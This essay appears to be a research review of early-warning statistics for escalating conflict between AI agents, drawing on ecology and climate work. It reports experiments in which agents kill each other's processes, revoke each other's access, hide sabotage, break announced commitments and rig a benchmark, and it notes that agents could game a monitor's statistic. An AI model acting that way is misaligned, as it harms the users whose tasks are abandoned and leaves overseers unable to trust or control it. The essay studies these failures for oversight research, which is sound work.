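All three pairs of agents are stable because their loop gain, k², is below one. But if a round lasts a minute, the pair with k = 0.99 takes over an hour to get halfway back to normal. If the agents have different gains, the rate at which disturbances fade depends on √(k₁k₂) instead of k.

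Whether the monitor detects the warning depends on which series it records. In this model, x depends on the other agent's last act and not on its own, and the two agents' disturbances are independent, so the lag-1 autocorrelation of x alone is zero at every value of k. A monitor that logged only one agent and computed this textbook indicator would find no warning sign even at k = 0.99. The autocorrelation at lag 2 is k², because a provocation takes two rounds to come back to the agent that made it.

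Variance rises in either agent's log as k increases, but it can also rise for other reasons. If the disturbances double in size while k stays at 0.5, the variance goes from 1.3 to 5.3, as it does when k climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. Larger disturbances alone would leave the autocorrelation at 0.5, so measuring both helps distinguish the two cases. Autocorrelation can also mislead, because a long outage that affects both agents raises it without any retaliation.

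The other difficulty is that short records give imprecise estimates. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is roughly √((1 − k²)/n) for n observations. With 50 rounds, that is 0.12 at k = 0.5, 0.10 at k = 0.7 and 0.06 at k = 0.9. If k rises from 0.7 to 0.9 between one stretch of 50 rounds and the next, the expected difference of about 0.2 has a standard error of 0.12. A monitor that requires a difference of two standard errors would therefore miss the rise more often than not. Estimates from short series also tend to be too low, by about 0.07 at k = 0.9 with 50 rounds.

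The variance is even harder to estimate. With 50 rounds, the standard error of the estimate is about 26% of the true variance at k = 0.5 and 62% at k = 0.9. The slowing that the monitor is meant to detect makes the estimate less precise, because successive rounds repeat more of the same information. For estimating the variance, 50 rounds at k = 0.9 are worth only about five independent ones.

### Yeast and a lake

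The cleanest experimental support comes from a yeast experiment reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012). The researchers grew yeast in sucrose, which the cells break down outside the cell, so each one feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down. A dense population therefore thrives, while a sparse one may starve. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they transferred one cell in 750.

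They first located the fold by starting populations at many densities under eight dilution factors. For each factor, they found the density at which a population settled and the critical density below which it died out. These two densities moved closer together as dilution increased, and every population collapsed at factors above about 1,600. After a day in salty water, populations under light dilution recovered while those under heavier dilution went extinct, which confirmed that populations closer to the threshold were more fragile.

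The team then kept populations at fixed dilution factors and followed their natural fluctuations for five days, with at least 46 replicates. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, began to rise substantially at a factor of around 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. The autocorrelation time, roughly how long a fluctuation lasts, rose from under two days to more than a week, with most of the increase at factors above 1,200. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as an indicator, did not change systematically.

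This is strong evidence that a real system with a fold slows down before reaching it, but weaker evidence that the slowdown would work as an alarm. Dai and colleagues compared dozens of copies of a population under each set of constant conditions, whereas the overseer of two feuding agents has one copy of the system, and its conditions are changing.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) came closer to that situation with an experiment on a whole lake. Small fish dominated the lake, and the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat them. The lake already had 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 more in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the adults produced about 1,300 young in 2009. The researchers compared the lake with a neighbouring one that bass already dominated. They tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, and computed the indicators each day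 from the previous 28 days.

In the summer of 2009, the variance of chlorophyll in the lake rose well above that in the comparison lake, and the estimated rate of recovery fell close to zero. The food web finished its transition around August 2010, more than a year after these signs appeared. Carpenter and colleagues call the conditions ideal. They changed the lake slowly relative to how fast algae respond, measured it often, and could rule out the weather as a cause because the comparison lake shared it.

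The year of warning should be interpreted with care because it is measured to the completion of the change. The signs appeared when the food web was already reorganising, and the experiment was not designed to test whether the shift could still be reversed. For agents, lead time ends at the point of no return, which may come long before a feud ends.

Scheffer and colleagues collected further examples from other researchers' records. Autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the onset of Antarctic glaciation 34 million years ago. The variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure, although predicting seizures far ahead remains very difficult. In financial markets, volatility increased before some major events, but others followed an unusual calm. Traders who discover a reliable pattern also tend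 to destroy it by profiting from it. Similarly, agents that know which statistic a monitor uses might make that statistic unreliable, for instance by spacing out their hostile acts.

Data on groups of people are scarcer. Kuehn and colleagues analysed about 477 million Twitter messages from 2009 and found that the variance and autocorrelation of hashtag use rose before Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas. They presented this as a first step, using events whose dates they already knew. But people write more about Christmas as it approaches, and busier hashtags generally vary more, so the growing number of messages is enough to explain the rising variance without any loss of stability. Two agents that clash more as a scheduled software release approaches could produce the same pattern.

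### Sudden changes without slowing

Critical slowing down warns of one route to collapse. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes that route from two others. Noise can push a system out of a state that is still very stable, and conditions can change too quickly for the system to keep up.

The last of these is the least intuitive because no valley has to flatten. In their simplest model, a system moves towards a target at a rate m times its distance from it. If the target moves at a steady speed r, the system ends up r/m behind it, and tips if this lag exceeds some limit. Suppose two agents adjust their use of a shared server by closing a tenth of the gap to its capacity each minute, and start deleting each other's jobs once they exceed the capacity by 50 requests. If the capacity falls by 4 requests a minute, the excess levels off at 40 and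 they stay peaceful. If it falls by 6 a minute, the excess grows towards 60 and the deletions begin. Small disturbances fade equally quickly in both cases, so neither autocorrelation nor variance shows which will end in conflict.

Even when the valley does flatten, the method can fail if conditions change too quickly. Ashwin and colleagues explain that the analysis assumes conditions drift much more slowly than the system recovers, which is not guaranteed. The assumption is bound to fail close to the threshold, where recovery becomes arbitrarily slow. In the two-agent model, the variance in the table applies only after k has been constant for a long time. The formula's variance grows without limit as k approaches 1, but if k climbs steadily from 0.5 to 1 over 20 rounds, the actual variance reaches only about 6.5. Twenty rounds of a single conflict are too few to measure even that increase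 reliably.

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews other exceptions. In one model of a food chain across six habitat patches, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, with no prior change in the variance or skewness of any population. In another model, a prey population became less variable as it approached extinction, although its autocorrelation rose. In a third, which included juveniles, adults and predators, the usual signs appeared only in the juveniles, and only when the random disturbances affected juveniles alone. The zero autocorrelation in a single agent's log is a small example of the same problem.

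Their review also covers systems of many connected patches, such as patches of vegetation, in which a collapse in one can spread to its neighbours. The whole system may collapse while almost every patch is still far from its own threshold. In a company with hundreds of agents, the equivalent would be a single feud that draws in other agents. Averages over all agents might look normal until the feud had spread, so a monitor would need to look at small groups as well.

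Slowing can also occur without a later collapse. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showed that slowing is not specific to tipping points and indicates, more broadly, that a system is becoming sensitive to disturbance. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of grazed prey in which variance and autocorrelation rise and then fall as the population declines smoothly. An overseer may still want to know that two agents are taking longer to settle their clashes, but the delay does not prove that an irreversible break is near.

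### Cases selected after the fact

Most evidence from past events is biased because researchers look for a collapse in the record and then check whether the indicators rose before it. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) tested how this selection affects the results. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size, and they kept every parameter constant so that there was no approaching threshold to detect. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 runs.

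For each of these runs, they calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window that ended just before the collapse. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is +1 if the values always rise, −1 if they always fall, and near zero if there is no trend. Many of the collapsing runs had markedly higher values than otherwise identical runs that survived. A population that dies out by chance has to make a rapid series of moves in the same direction. That series looks highly autocorrelated and inflates the variance, even though the pull back towards safety has not weakened.

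Boettiger and Hastings argue that the eventual collapse of these populations doesn't prove the alarm was right, because at the time of the forecast each was still more likely to recover than to die out. A fair test of an indicator for conflicts between agents therefore needs logs of exchanges that became heated and then subsided, as well as famous incidents. The number of false alarms in practice will depend on how common those exchanges are.

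Researchers have long used Greenland's ice cores to test for warning signals in real data. During the last ice age, the climate there repeatedly warmed within decades, in episodes known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) reports that Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined the ice-core record in 2010 and found warning signals very hard to observe, and it concludes that the warmings were partly the result of noise. In *Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (2011), Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues found weak signals, but only by pooling the events. An overseer who has to pool many conflicts to see a signal can learn something about agents in general but can't use it to stop the current conflict.

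Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured recovery directly, using the brief cooling that follows large volcanic eruptions. The same ice records both the eruption and the climate's response. Lohmann averaged over hundreds of eruptions between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago, using eight measurements such as oxygen isotopes, dust and sea salt. The response stayed the same as the abrupt warmings approached, so there was no sign of slowing. Before the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods, however, some key measurements showed a larger response and a slower recovery.

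Lohmann then computed the usual statistics from the same ice. Almost all of the eight measurements showed warning signals before both kinds of event, though with only weak confidence for the warmings. Many showed these signals without any directly measured slowing, and some did the reverse. This disagreement is a good reason to prefer the direct test where possible. The test is much easier to run on software than on glaciers, since an operator can restart a harmless service on purpose and time how long both agents take to return to their normal behaviour.

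Scheffer and colleagues note that such a probe can be very small, so it need not push the system over its threshold. That is probably true in a test environment, but an agent may treat a small restart as sabotage, and near a fold even small pushes are dangerous. An operator who wants to probe live agents should be ready to pause them.

### Better statistical tests

One response to these failures is to look for a more specific pattern than a rise. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an approximate model of a fold to their 266 chance collapses. The model's parameter for whether the system was moving towards the threshold did not differ from zero in any of the collapses. They caution that the approach can still suffer from selection bias, and it depends on guessing the right kind of threshold.

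Others have trained machine-learning classifiers to recognise an approaching bifurcation or estimate where it lies. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that these methods can do what a simple trend cannot, but that the accuracy of most methods for locating the threshold is unclear when data are scarce. Data on conflicts between agents are scarce, so a classifier would presumably have to learn from simulated feuds, and any errors in how the simulation modelled retaliation would affect its predictions.

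Masuda's own method uses only the variance. A noise source that slowly gets louder can produce a Kendall's τ close to one with no threshold anywhere near, so Masuda looks at the shape of the increase. Near a bifurcation at u_c, the variance should grow as

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

where u is the condition that is changing, such as the load on a server. The exponent γ is 1/2 for a fold and 1 for several other bifurcations. It is also 1 in the two-agent model, where 1/(1 − k²) is close to 1/(2(1 − k)) when k is near one. At each new value of u, the method fits both this curve and a straight line to the variances so far. It raises an alarm when the curve fits clearly better three times in a row, and the fitted u_c is its forecast of the threshold.

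In 100 simulated runs of a system with two valleys, the method detected the approaching fold at u = 3.08 every time. In one run, the alarm came at u = 2.70 with a close forecast of 3.19. But the forecasts varied considerably between runs, and those made at the earliest alarms placed the fold much too near. An overseer could take the alarm seriously but treat the forecast as a rough guess.

The method needs a lot of data. Masuda used 100 observations for each value of u, and the rule can't raise an alarm before the tenth value, so it needs at least 1,000 observations. Agents that interact every second would supply these in 17 minutes, but agents that clash once an hour would take six weeks, and somebody would probably change a prompt, a tool or a model in that time.

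### The claim that feedback rules out any warning

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) makes the broader objection that systems driven by strong feedback collapse in a discontinuous jump, so standard indicators give no advance warning. If this were right, it would probably apply to retaliation too, since retaliation is feedback.

Truong and Truong's main model tracks the shares of N options, such as the words a language model might produce. In each round, the model raises every share to the power α and rescales the shares to sum to one, which favours already popular options when α exceeds one. It then spreads a fraction β of the total evenly over all options. They show that an even mix is stable as long as α is below 1/(1 − β). Above that threshold, one option's share jumps to almost the whole total, and reducing α slightly afterwards does not undo the jump.

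A system with a threshold and a jump can still give warning. Truong and Truong calculate that a small departure from the even mix is multiplied by (1 − β)α each round, and the threshold is where this factor equals one. Recovery must therefore slow down as the system approaches the threshold. With their value of β = 0.003, a small imbalance takes about 6 rounds to halve at α = 0.9, 53 at α = 0.99 and 231 at α = 1. If small random disturbances also affect the shares, the formulas from the two-agent model apply with k = (1 − β)α, and both autocorrelation and variance rise.

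An abrupt jump does not rule out slowing beforehand. A fold also produces an abrupt jump with hysteresis, and the yeast slowed down before going through one. Slowing depends on whether the valley flattens before the system leaves it, not on how far the system falls afterwards.

The objection is partly right, because Truong and Truong's claim concerns statistics based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Near an even mix, entropy changes only with the square of an imbalance, so an imbalance that is clear in the shares may barely change the entropy. A monitor should therefore record the shares themselves. In their experiments with a small neural network, the even and the collapsed state could both persist from about 97% of the threshold upwards, so a large shock in that range could cause a collapse before the threshold is reached. But the recovery factor there is already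 0.97 and an imbalance takes 23 rounds to halve, so an observer who watched for long enough could have seen the slow recovery.

### What a conflict between agents must be like

Critical slowing down can warn of escalation only if the agents have a normal state to which they return after minor clashes. A pair that has just met has no such state, and neither does a pair whose conflict grows from its first exchange. The invented feud over the payment form ended after five moves, so no statistic that depends on fluctuations around a normal level could have warned of it. A simple rule against changing another agent's permissions could have stopped it at the fourth move.

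Restraint must also weaken slowly compared with the pair's recovery. A pair with a gain of k = 0.9 takes about seven rounds to get halfway back to normal, and an observer needs at least two stretches of 50 rounds to see a large change in k. The gain would therefore have to drift over several hundred rounds. Slowly growing load, a worsening shortage of shared capacity, or notes in which agents accumulate grievances might cause such a drift. A new model version or an edited instruction changes the gain too abruptly for this method.

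Critical slowing down can warn of escalation only if small disturbances keep arriving, stay roughly the same size and have causes that the monitor can identify. The monitor should measure each agent's hostility and the agents' combined hostility, and compare both with the levels in a similar group that faces the same outages and deadlines, much as Carpenter and colleagues compared their lake with a second one. Few conflicts between two agents will meet all of these conditions. The method is more promising for a large group that has shared a resource for weeks and usually recovers from occasional rule-breaking, because such a group produces thousands of interactions and its restraint can wear away slowly.

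## Experiments in which AI agents come into conflict

Anthropic ran an experiment much like the invented feud over the payment form after seeing similar behaviour in a real deployment. Other researchers have had language models play the leaders of nuclear powers, or choose only between attacking and waiting. The records of these experiments contain some evidence of what agents do before they do serious harm, though none of the researchers was trying to build an alarm.

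### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic gave each of three copies of the same Claude model its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A fourth machine ran a Python backend, the part of an application that users don't see. Each agent had to migrate this backend to a different programming language from the other two, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed the agents for four hours per episode.

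A single backend could not end up in three languages, so each agent's progress threatened the others'. Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. In fact, all three were only following instructions, and nothing in the reported task suggested deliberate obstruction. Van Evera's third type of spiral, the unwitting one, starts the same way.

The agents then protected their own work and attacked the others'. They wrote scripts that found competing processes and killed them in a loop, disabled one another's user accounts, and released increasingly aggressive self-copying programs. Some concealed their sabotage from the others. In many episodes, one agent ended the contest by revoking the others' administrator rights or blocking their logins.

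The first kill script would be good evidence that a conflict had begun, because it reduces what another agent can do, and it leaves a clear trace in the system logs. But it would be a poor predictor of the outcome, since sabotage was common to all the models, including Mythos 5, whose episodes nearly all ended peacefully. An overseer would probably still want an alarm for it, because sabotage does damage even if a truce follows.

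An agent's written reasoning might give a more specific warning. In one episode, Mythos Preview wrote that it could revoke the other agents' rights, called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and then considered whether it was justified "if the alternative is an infinite deploy war". A monitor that read this text could have paused the agent before it acted. But revoking access takes a single command, so the warning might come only seconds before the action, too late for a human reader to intervene.

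Anthropic reports no test of either indicator, or of any other. Its episodes would suit such a test well because they all began under the same conditions, and some ended in lockouts while others ended in truces. A researcher would not have to select famous disasters after the fact, a practice Boettiger and Hastings warned against. The test would measure how long after the first kill script a lockout came, and how often a kill script appeared without a lockout.

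### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. One agent could win by force, locking the others out. All but one could become passive and refuse to continue. All three could agree to a truce, by standing down or some other arrangement. The remaining episodes never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with the newer models (Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5) were over within two hours, while dozens with the two older models remained unresolved.

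Successful truces began when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. These agents wrote apologies in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Anthropic says the older models kept escalating partly because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

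The 98% figure understates how aggressively Mythos 5 acted. Anthropic observes that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. Such an episode ends in a truce even though two of the three agents lost access along the way. Anyone using these results to judge risk should therefore ask for the most severe act in each episode as well as the final outcome.

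Greater skill probably made lockouts faster. Anthropic explains that newer models can work for longer partly because they overcome more obstacles without help. To an agent with a single assignment, a rival that keeps replacing its work is another obstacle, and revoking the rival's access is an effective way to remove it. A more skilled agent will find that option sooner and carry it out with fewer mistakes. It can do this without asking why the rival is there, which Anthropic regards as a separate ability. An alarm that left enough time to stop Opus 4.6 might therefore come too late to stop Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 is more likely to make peace in the end.

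Some lockouts could be reversed because they had destroyed nothing essential. The winning agent still had administrator rights and could restore the others' access once it understood the conflict. The agents that had lost access could not reverse the lockout themselves and depended on the winner to change course.

A truce can also leave users with something they didn't ask for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a tournament that compared the application's performance in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions.

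Anthropic gave the agents conflicting goals, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents will come into conflict in ordinary work. It is better evidence of what happens once they do, because the agents assumed hostility and resorted to sabotage on their own. But every episode involved copies of a single Claude model with enough access to lock each other out. Agents from different companies, or with narrower permissions, may behave differently.

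### Identical agents that defect together

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could message each other all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced everyone's reward.

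Most of the indicators described so far give no warning when agents defect simultaneously. Measuring a reply gain requires an act and a response to it, and detecting a rising rate of hostile acts requires several acts spread over time. If every agent defects in the same round, the log shows only cooperation before that round. Players in a game can recover in later rounds, but if ten copies of an agent all decide at once to claim the last of a shared budget, there is no lead time, because the first visible sign of conflict is also the point of no return.

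Agents may not do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then acted. In one game, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each is tempted to order the expensive dish, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke their announcements 97% of the time and settled on ordering the expensive dish in every round. Each earned 2 points a round, when they could have earned 3.

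Counting broken announcements would have been a misleading way to monitor these games. Copies of Llama-4-Maverick broke theirs 98% of the time, but in the opposite direction, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned nearly 3 points each. Early behaviour could also be misleading. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, after they had seen the results.

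The private plans were more informative. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches appeared in the agent's plan. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must volunteer to make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Its plans contained only 4.5% of its breaches, and it committed the rest on impulse. These percentages give the share of breaches that agents had planned. Evaluating a monitor also requires its false-alarm rate, which depends on how often agents planned a breach and then kept their word.

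Because copies of an agent are similar, an overseer can learn a lot about how the rest will behave by testing a few before deployment. These tests can reveal a risk of escalation even when the live system gives no warning.

### The attack-or-wait game

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, studied a game in which retaliation is impossible because the first attack ends the game. In each period, copies of one model simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

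Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, running 20 games per model in each of four conditions. Every game stopped after ten periods if no agent had attacked, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

| Condition | Games with an attack, out of 80 | Attack came in period 1 | More than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 (65%) | 51 | 27 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 (81%) | 59 | 51 |
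| Two agents, known length | 80 (100%) | 60 | 52 |
| Two agents with messages, unknown length | 34 (43%) | 33 | 7 |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before either agent had done anything the other could react to. No indicator based on behaviour could have given advance warning of those 51 attacks.

The joint attacks in the basic game don't require any special tendency to act together, because identical agents can strike simultaneously if each is fairly likely to strike. GPT-5 Mini's games ended in an attack 75% of the time, as we would expect if each copy independently attacked with a probability of one half (1 − 0.5² = 0.75). Both copies would then attack in a quarter of the games. The same calculation for all four models predicts about 26 joint attacks, and there were 27.

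A third agent also raises the risk, partly because there is one more agent that might attack. For the three models other than Sonnet, the extra potential attacker alone would raise the share of games with an attack from 87% to about 94%, and the actual figure was 98%. Sonnet's increase is harder to explain this way, because it never attacked in the basic game but six of its 20 three-agent games ended in an attack.

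When agents knew that a game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack, even with Sonnet. Many agents reasoned that nothing would deter an attack in the last period, so they had no reason to wait in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This suggests that overseers could treat a known end date as a warning sign before any hostile act occurs.

Allowing messages appeared to reduce the share of games with an attack, which fell from 65% to 43%. Reassurance from the other agent probably did not cause most of this fall, because agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, and attacks in the first period had already dropped from 51 to 33. Perhaps the prospect of talking made agents more willing to wait, or the mention of messages in the prompt made the game seem more cooperative. Games that got past the first period almost always stayed peaceful,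 with or without messages.

Chupilkin also recorded each agent's explanation of its choice and sorted the explanations by theme, but did not test whether they predicted attacks. The prompt lists the action first and the reasoning last, so many of the explanations were probably justifications written after the choice. They therefore may not be a fair test of whether written reasoning can warn of an attack.

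The rules severely limit what the result shows. The agents had no task to complete and no response milder than an attack, and the prompt described a successful surprise attack as the best possible outcome. The game provides evidence about when agents strike first, but not about how a small clash grows into a large one.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave agents far more room to escalate gradually. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's announcement or action until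 both had chosen.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions based on Kahn's. Payne scored each action from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models could not see the scores. An all-out conventional war scored 100, and the first actual use of a nuclear weapon scored 450. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push an action one to three steps higher, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

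At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. It used them in all eight of its appearances in those games, but in only one of its six appearances in games without a deadline (a game against itself counts as two appearances). Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But a deadline removes the threat of retaliation in much the same way as the known last period in Chupilkin's game, and an overseer can know about it from the start.

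In one of these games, a monitor that tracked only actions could have missed the approach of a nuclear strike. Two turns before the end, GPT-5.2 announced and carried out a deployment of nuclear weapons, with a score of 175. On the next turn it announced a nuclear threat, at 350, but launched only a conventional attack, at 80. On the last turn it announced and chose a series of nuclear strikes, at 725, which an accident turned into all-out war. Its actions had become milder just before the strike, while the scores of its announcements roughly doubled each turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had learned to dismiss the announcements as bluffs and expected a conventional attack.

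Announcements were not generally reliable, though. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At the middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than it had announced 70% of the time. A monitor that learned to trust Claude's announcements at low levels would therefore have underestimated its actions most of the time at the middle levels, when the stakes were higher.

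Threats rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Their success rates were almost the same. Opponents de-escalated even less often after nuclear use, though Payne gives the rate as 18% in one passage and 14% (four of 28 cases) in another.

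The count of threats doesn't establish Payne's conclusion that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The 208 unsuccessful threats include cases in which the opponent carried on as before. Models also tended to threaten when a crisis was already getting worse, so to judge the threats' effect, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated after similar turns without a threat.

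Payne's study comes closest to testing a predictor, because every model had to forecast its opponent's next action. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual score 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. A 50-point margin is generous at the lower end of the ladder, where a forecast of border incursions (50) would count as correct if all-out conventional war (100) followed. Underestimates of at least 200 points are more important, and they made up between 6% and 11% of forecasts. Several came near deadlines and decided the game. In one case, Gemini predicted only a threat, even though it had noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike.

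The rules encouraged the models to escalate. On each turn, territory moved to the side that had chosen the more severe action, and a large enough lead won the game. Concessions earned nothing. Threats to destroy cities gained their full value only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, and in one storyline the leader was told that "all options must be considered". A model that refused to concede may therefore have been playing well rather than showing an aggressive character. The differences between models under the same rules are more informative, although 21 games are too few to measure them precisely. For example, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns. However, each pair played only once, and the two games used different storylines.

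### Single answers and fifteen-day runs

Such experiments date back to at least 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues add in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that these escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which would make monitoring harder. The models tested are now long out of date.

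Jensen and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice questions written by experts. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a state had to decide how far to escalate. In those scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers and to threaten to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Payne's 95% is the share of games that included nuclear use, while the lower figure here is a rate per decision. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. The number of decisions therefore accounts for a good part of the gap, and the deadlines, the scoring and the presence of an opponent may account for the rest. A low rate of severe acts per decision is not very reassuring for agents that make hundreds of decisions a day.

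Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Because the same model can respond differently to the same crisis, a monitor that sees only the situation can at best estimate the probability of a nuclear threat. It also needs to watch what the agent is preparing to do.

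*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) makes the most optimistic claim about prediction, suggesting that early data could be used to forecast how a simulated town of AI agents will end up. Akkil and colleagues ran five towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents could vote on rules and trade, but also punch one another, steal and commit arson. Akkil and colleagues found that the number of such crimes diverged between the towns within the first week and that the final outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They did not test whether a forecast from early data would be accurate.

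Waiting a week would have been too long in the town run by Grok 4.1 Fast, where all ten agents died within four days. If outcomes are fixed by the end of the first week, a warning at that stage also comes too late to change them. Crime was a poor predictor of survival. In the Gemini town, crime kept rising for the full 15 days and all ten agents survived, while the GPT-5-mini town had very few crimes and all its agents died.

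The towns also differed by model from the start, and repeated runs of each town were broadly alike. Anyone who knew which model ran a town could therefore have predicted its general outcome on the first day without watching it. A better test would compare many runs of the same model under the same rules to see whether the first few hours can distinguish runs that later collapse from those that recover.

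## Experiments on the erosion of cooperative norms

Researchers have studied the decline of cooperation in groups for decades, mostly with people. One recent experiment comes close to the test that the simulated towns lacked. The researchers followed about 500 groups under identical rules and asked whether the first few rounds showed where each member would end up.

### The public goods game

Experiments on shared rules often use a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing.

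Suppose five players receive 12 coins each and can contribute any number of them to a pool, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among all five. For each coin contributed, the contributor gets back 0.4 coins and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains one. If all five contribute everything, each finishes with 24 coins. If one player keeps everything while the other four contribute everything, that player finishes with 31.2 and the others with 19.2 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 12. The incentives match those of the prisoner's dilemma, but because players can choose how much to contribute, cooperation can fade gradually.

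In laboratory games like those of the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people typically start by contributing a substantial share of their money to a common pool and give less as the rounds go by. The leading explanation is conditional cooperation. Many people contribute more when they expect others to, while a minority contribute little whatever the others do.

One free rider can be enough to drive down contributions across a whole group. Suppose four players each contribute whatever the other members gave on average in the previous round, and a fifth never contributes. The four start at 10 coins. Each of them then sees three contributions of 10 and one of zero, and gives 7.5. Over the next four rounds, their contributions fall to 5.6, 4.2, 3.2 and 2.4. Nobody retaliates, and without the free rider the four would have kept giving 10 coins indefinitely. If two of the five players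 were free riders, the others' contributions would halve every round.

### What three rounds revealed in Honduras

For *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) recruited 2,591 people from 134 villages in western Honduras. Random groups of five played ten rounds with the payoffs described above, in lempiras. Players earned between 98 and 290 lempiras, in a region where a typical day's income is about 50. They knew their partners came from the same village, but not who those partners were or how many rounds there would be.

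The average contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but the number of players who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave all 12 lempiras hardly changed. After the third round, contributions had visibly separated into a low cluster and a high one. The variance between players grew by nearly a quarter. This differs from the rising variance in critical slowing down, which is measured within one system over time.

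Papamichalis and colleagues then tried to predict who would finish on the high path, using only the average, variability and trend of each player's first three contributions. Their model had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.83. This means that if we pick one player who finished high and one who finished low at random, there is an 83% chance that the model gave the higher score to the player who finished high. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1.

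The early level mattered most. Each additional lempira in a player's early average multiplied the odds of finishing high by 1.85. The trend added almost nothing, and its small effect could have been chance. This is partly because the slope of a line fitted to three rounds depends only on the first and third values, so a single unusual choice can reverse it.

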